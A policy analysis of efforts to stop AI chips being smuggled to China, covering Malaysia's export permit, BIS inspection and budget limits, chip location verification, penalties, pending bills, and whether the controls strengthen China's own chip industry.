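Malaysia acted before the United States did. In July 2025 its trade ministry began requiring a permit to export American AI chips or move them through the country, according to The Star's *Miti imposes permit requirement on US-origin AI chip exports* (2025). Traders must notify the ministry at least 30 days ahead if they know or reasonably suspect that somebody will misuse the goods. Malaysia still listed the permit rule as current a year later in a WTO notification, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026).

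Applicants for Malaysia's permit for advanced AI chips must attach a re-export licence from the country of origin and the manufacturer's classification of the chip, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*. The permit therefore depends on American approval. But the law behind it mainly concerns weapons of mass destruction, and Baker McKenzie's lawyers were unsure how closely officials would examine sales to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work. Smugglers who declare servers as other goods do not apply for the permit.

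The government also proposed making traders file a statement from the final user and giving its officers wider powers. Tan, Sum and Ng (2025) reported in *Malaysia* that it was aiming to make these changes in January 2026 or later. Such a statement gives investigators a name to check, although Hsu's example shows how easily a trader can invent one.

### Inspection after delivery

In the 2025 financial year, BIS made 1,840 checks on buyers of all kinds of controlled products in 73 countries. Only 54 took place before BIS decided on a licence. The other 1,786 took place after delivery, when an inspector can find that a server is missing but can rarely recover it.

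Officers at American embassies and consulates carried out about 88 per cent of the checks. According to a proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026), there were only 11 such officers in 2025, many of them responsible for several countries. Each therefore averaged nearly 150 checks, or almost three a week. An officer with that workload has little time to switch on a few thousand servers, and prosecutors say the Super Micro group prepared its dummy servers for such a visit.

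Good inspections also don't help unless officials act on the findings. A former Commerce official told CBS News that BIS officers had found suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia that had received Nvidia chips, but that their superiors did nothing. Commerce did not respond to the allegation.

In his written testimony to Congress, *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) described BIS's enforcement resources as "spread too thin" and said the unit should be orders of magnitude larger.

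| | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit's budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement unit's positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

The totals for the whole bureau come from Torres Trade Law. The enforcement unit's current budget is less than the $160.8 million in chips that Hsu agreed to buy from a vacant office suite, and the unit polices all controlled exports, including aircraft parts and chipmaking machines.

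The bureau has also been losing existing staff. Former officials told CBS News that up to 50 skilled employees had left in 18 months, including its main expert on chips, and several senior posts are vacant. Commerce also assigned BIS agents to guard Secretary Lutnick, which it says was a temporary response to threats. According to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), three or four agents usually served at a time, out of fewer than 200. That is about 2 per cent, so the departures probably did more harm. Commerce's inspector general began examining the bureau's oversight of advanced chips on 20 November.

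### Checking where a chip is

A location check replaces the inspector's visit with a message to the chip. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the most discussed method, which uses trusted servers at known places:

1. A server in, say, Kuala Lumpur sends the chip a message.
2. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that identifies it.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

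Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the greatest possible distance to the chip is:

distance = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply after 4 milliseconds means the chip is within 400 kilometres of Kuala Lumpur. Mainland China is about 2,000 kilometres away, so a chip there would take at least 20 milliseconds to reply. A slow reply may only be due to a poor connection. A smuggler can also delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is outside China, as long as nobody has extracted its key.

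The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China. The check could also expose dummy servers, because they contain no working chip to sign the reply. But a server switched off in a warehouse cannot reply either, so the check needs a deadline after which a missing reply counts against the owner.

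Nvidia and other companies used to object that tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a program that sends data from the server to Nvidia, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The tool works with Hopper chips, but it can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only for Blackwell and later generations.

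Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips so far, less than 2 per cent of the number Nvidia was expected to make in 2026. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or how auditors will establish a chip's location. The tool cannot help with chips that smugglers have already moved, or show who is using a chip over the network.

### Penalties and prosecution

Charges can break up a network, and a guilty plea can lead investigators to other suspects. But both come late. Agents arrested Lui in October 2026 over shipments he allegedly made in 2023 and 2024, so a buyer could have trained several models on the chips before the arrest. Prosecutors also cannot easily reach the customers or dealers in China, where reselling the chips is legal.

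BIS points to a rise in penalties from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The largest recent penalties that Kessler cites did not involve AI accelerators. Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over chipmaking equipment, and Cadence paid $95 million over design software. Both are established companies with money to lose. Fines deter a front company far less than they deter its supplier, because a front company with a rented office can close. Large penalties would probably help most against chip smuggling by making server makers more careful, though no server maker has yet paid one in the main diversion cases.

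### The bills in Congress

Congress may soon pass some of these measures as part of the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to include three bills, and that his was the last agreement needed to do so.

| Bill | What it would do |
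|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Make Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limit Chinese companies' remote access |
| Match Act | Have the United States negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment, then impose controls on their companies |

A version of the Chip Security Act that passed a House committee in March would also require chipmakers to report credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. This would change Nvidia's incentives, since exporters currently have little reason to look for smuggling.

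The AI Overwatch Act would change less than its name suggests, because BIS already refuses licences for Blackwells by default and President Trump has repeatedly supported keeping them from China. The Act would prevent an administration from reversing that policy for 18 months, but H200s could still be exported there. An earlier version gave Congress 30 days to block certain licences (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The House has separately passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce require licences for remote access, settling doubts about its authority to do so.

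The three bills are not yet law. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got the GAIN AI Act removed from the defence bill at a similar stage. That act would have given American customers first refusal on advanced chips. This time the White House has contributed provisions on overseas data centres, though by mid-November Trump had not endorsed the bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Beijing accuses American lawmakers of turning trade and technology into weapons.

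### What honest buyers and transit countries pay

The new licence requirements apply to every buyer in the five countries, most of whom have nothing to do with smuggling. BIS handled about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average to process each one. A Malaysian cloud company must now go through that process for new chips, while an American competitor in Malaysia can receive the same model without a licence if the exporter files its monthly reports. Data centres must also find out who ultimately owns or controls their customers, which is difficult even for investigators, as the Megaspeed case shows.

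The controls also harm countries that nobody accuses of smuggling. Holland & Knight warn that designers of advanced chips in Israel cannot qualify as "authorised", so those without BIS approval face immediate disruption.

More money for BIS may not shorten the wait for licenses. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* finds nothing in the budget request about the licensing backlog, and cites reports that BIS told licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants. Powers (2026) notes in *Mind the Gap* that Commerce is also engaging less with industry while it steps up enforcement. Engaging less partly undermines enforcement, which depends on sellers who understand the rules well enough to spot a suspicious order.

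Opponents of the GAIN AI Act argued that excessive controls could alienate partner countries and drive them to Chinese suppliers, according to Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips*. For now, China has few accelerators to offer them, and a Malaysian buyer would presumably have to wait behind Chinese customers. The risk will grow if Chinese production catches up with demand at home.

### Do the controls speed up China's own industry?

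Jensen Huang has long argued that American companies need to compete in China. Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so, but the case for selling does not depend on its motives. It runs as follows:

1. Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's chips buy Huawei's and other domestic ones.
2. The revenue pays for better Chinese chips and software.
3. With enough money and practice, Chinese companies can overcome their lack of advanced equipment and memory.
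4. The controls therefore end up strengthening the industry they are meant to hold back.

Chris McGuire and other supporters of restrictions reply that Huawei cannot make enough chips to replace Nvidia's. They argue that an Nvidia chip sold to China mostly adds to the country's computing power and rarely replaces a Huawei Ascend chip.

Demand has shifted to Chinese designers, who now supply most of the accelerators shipped in China. US controls caused only part of this shift, because Beijing also kept out Nvidia chips that the United States was willing to sell. Some demand also went to smuggled and rented chips, and stricter enforcement should send more of it to Huawei. But Huawei already has a waiting list, so it cannot serve many more customers in the short run.

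The money matters more over several years. Before the 2025 restriction, Chinese companies spent about two and a half times as much on H20s as Huawei spent on chipmaking equipment in 2024. If even part of that money went to domestic designers, they could place larger orders with SMIC and CXMT. But CXMT also has profits from ordinary memory, and SMIC has state subsidies that began before the chip restrictions, and selling Nvidia chips to China would not have ended either.

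Nvidia's case is stronger on software. Good software needs demanding users who find faults, and the state cannot buy those as easily as it buys machines. DeepSeek's engineers got far more out of each Ascend 950DT partly by improving their programs, which did not require an EUV machine. If they could have bought all the Nvidia chips they wanted, they would have had much less reason to do that work, and more Chinese developers would have stayed with CUDA.

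Revenue does less to speed up the production of more and better chips. China cannot buy an EUV machine at any price, and CXMT needs time on the production line as well as money to improve its HBM yields. Chinese companies have still beaten some forecasts, as Huawei did in early 2026 with a chip designed to use slower memory. Such workarounds raise output, but Chinese chips still lag behind Nvidia's.

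Even if all three premises hold to some degree, the controls backfire only if they add more chips to Chinese production than they keep out of China. Suppose Nvidia and AMD could deliver 900,000 H100e a year from 2027 to 2030, roughly what the United States had approved by May 2026, while Huawei's output grew by 40 per cent a year from 880,000 H100e. The table compares this with blocking the sales, in millions of H100e. All the growth rates are illustrative.

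| Year | Sales allowed, Huawei grows 40% | Sales blocked, Huawei grows 40% | Sales blocked, Huawei grows 57% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 2028 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 2029 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 2030 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| Total | 12.4 | 8.8 | 12.3 |

China would break even by the end of 2030 only if blocking the sales raised Huawei's growth from 40 to about 57 per cent every year. Even then, it would get fewer new chips each year until 2029 than if the sales went ahead, and more after that. Nvidia's argument is therefore much stronger for someone who cares about the 2030s than for someone who expects the next three years to decide the contest. The required growth rate would be higher if the United States let Nvidia sell newer chips over time, and lower if Beijing kept most of them out anyway.

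An effect that large looks unlikely before 2029. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make barely more computing power in 2028 than in 2026 if it depends on Chinese HBM. Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 has far faster growth than any in the table, but that growth comes from new memory factories, which depend more on lithography machines than on who wins Huawei's customers.

Limits on equipment therefore weaken the argument that limits on chips backfire, because they restrict what Huawei can buy with its extra revenue. But equipment limits could also backfire. Chinese factories have bought ASML's older immersion scanners because they work better than domestic ones, and about 20 per cent of ASML's revenue this year will come from China. If the Match Act cuts off those machines, Chinese toolmakers will gain customers who have no other choice.
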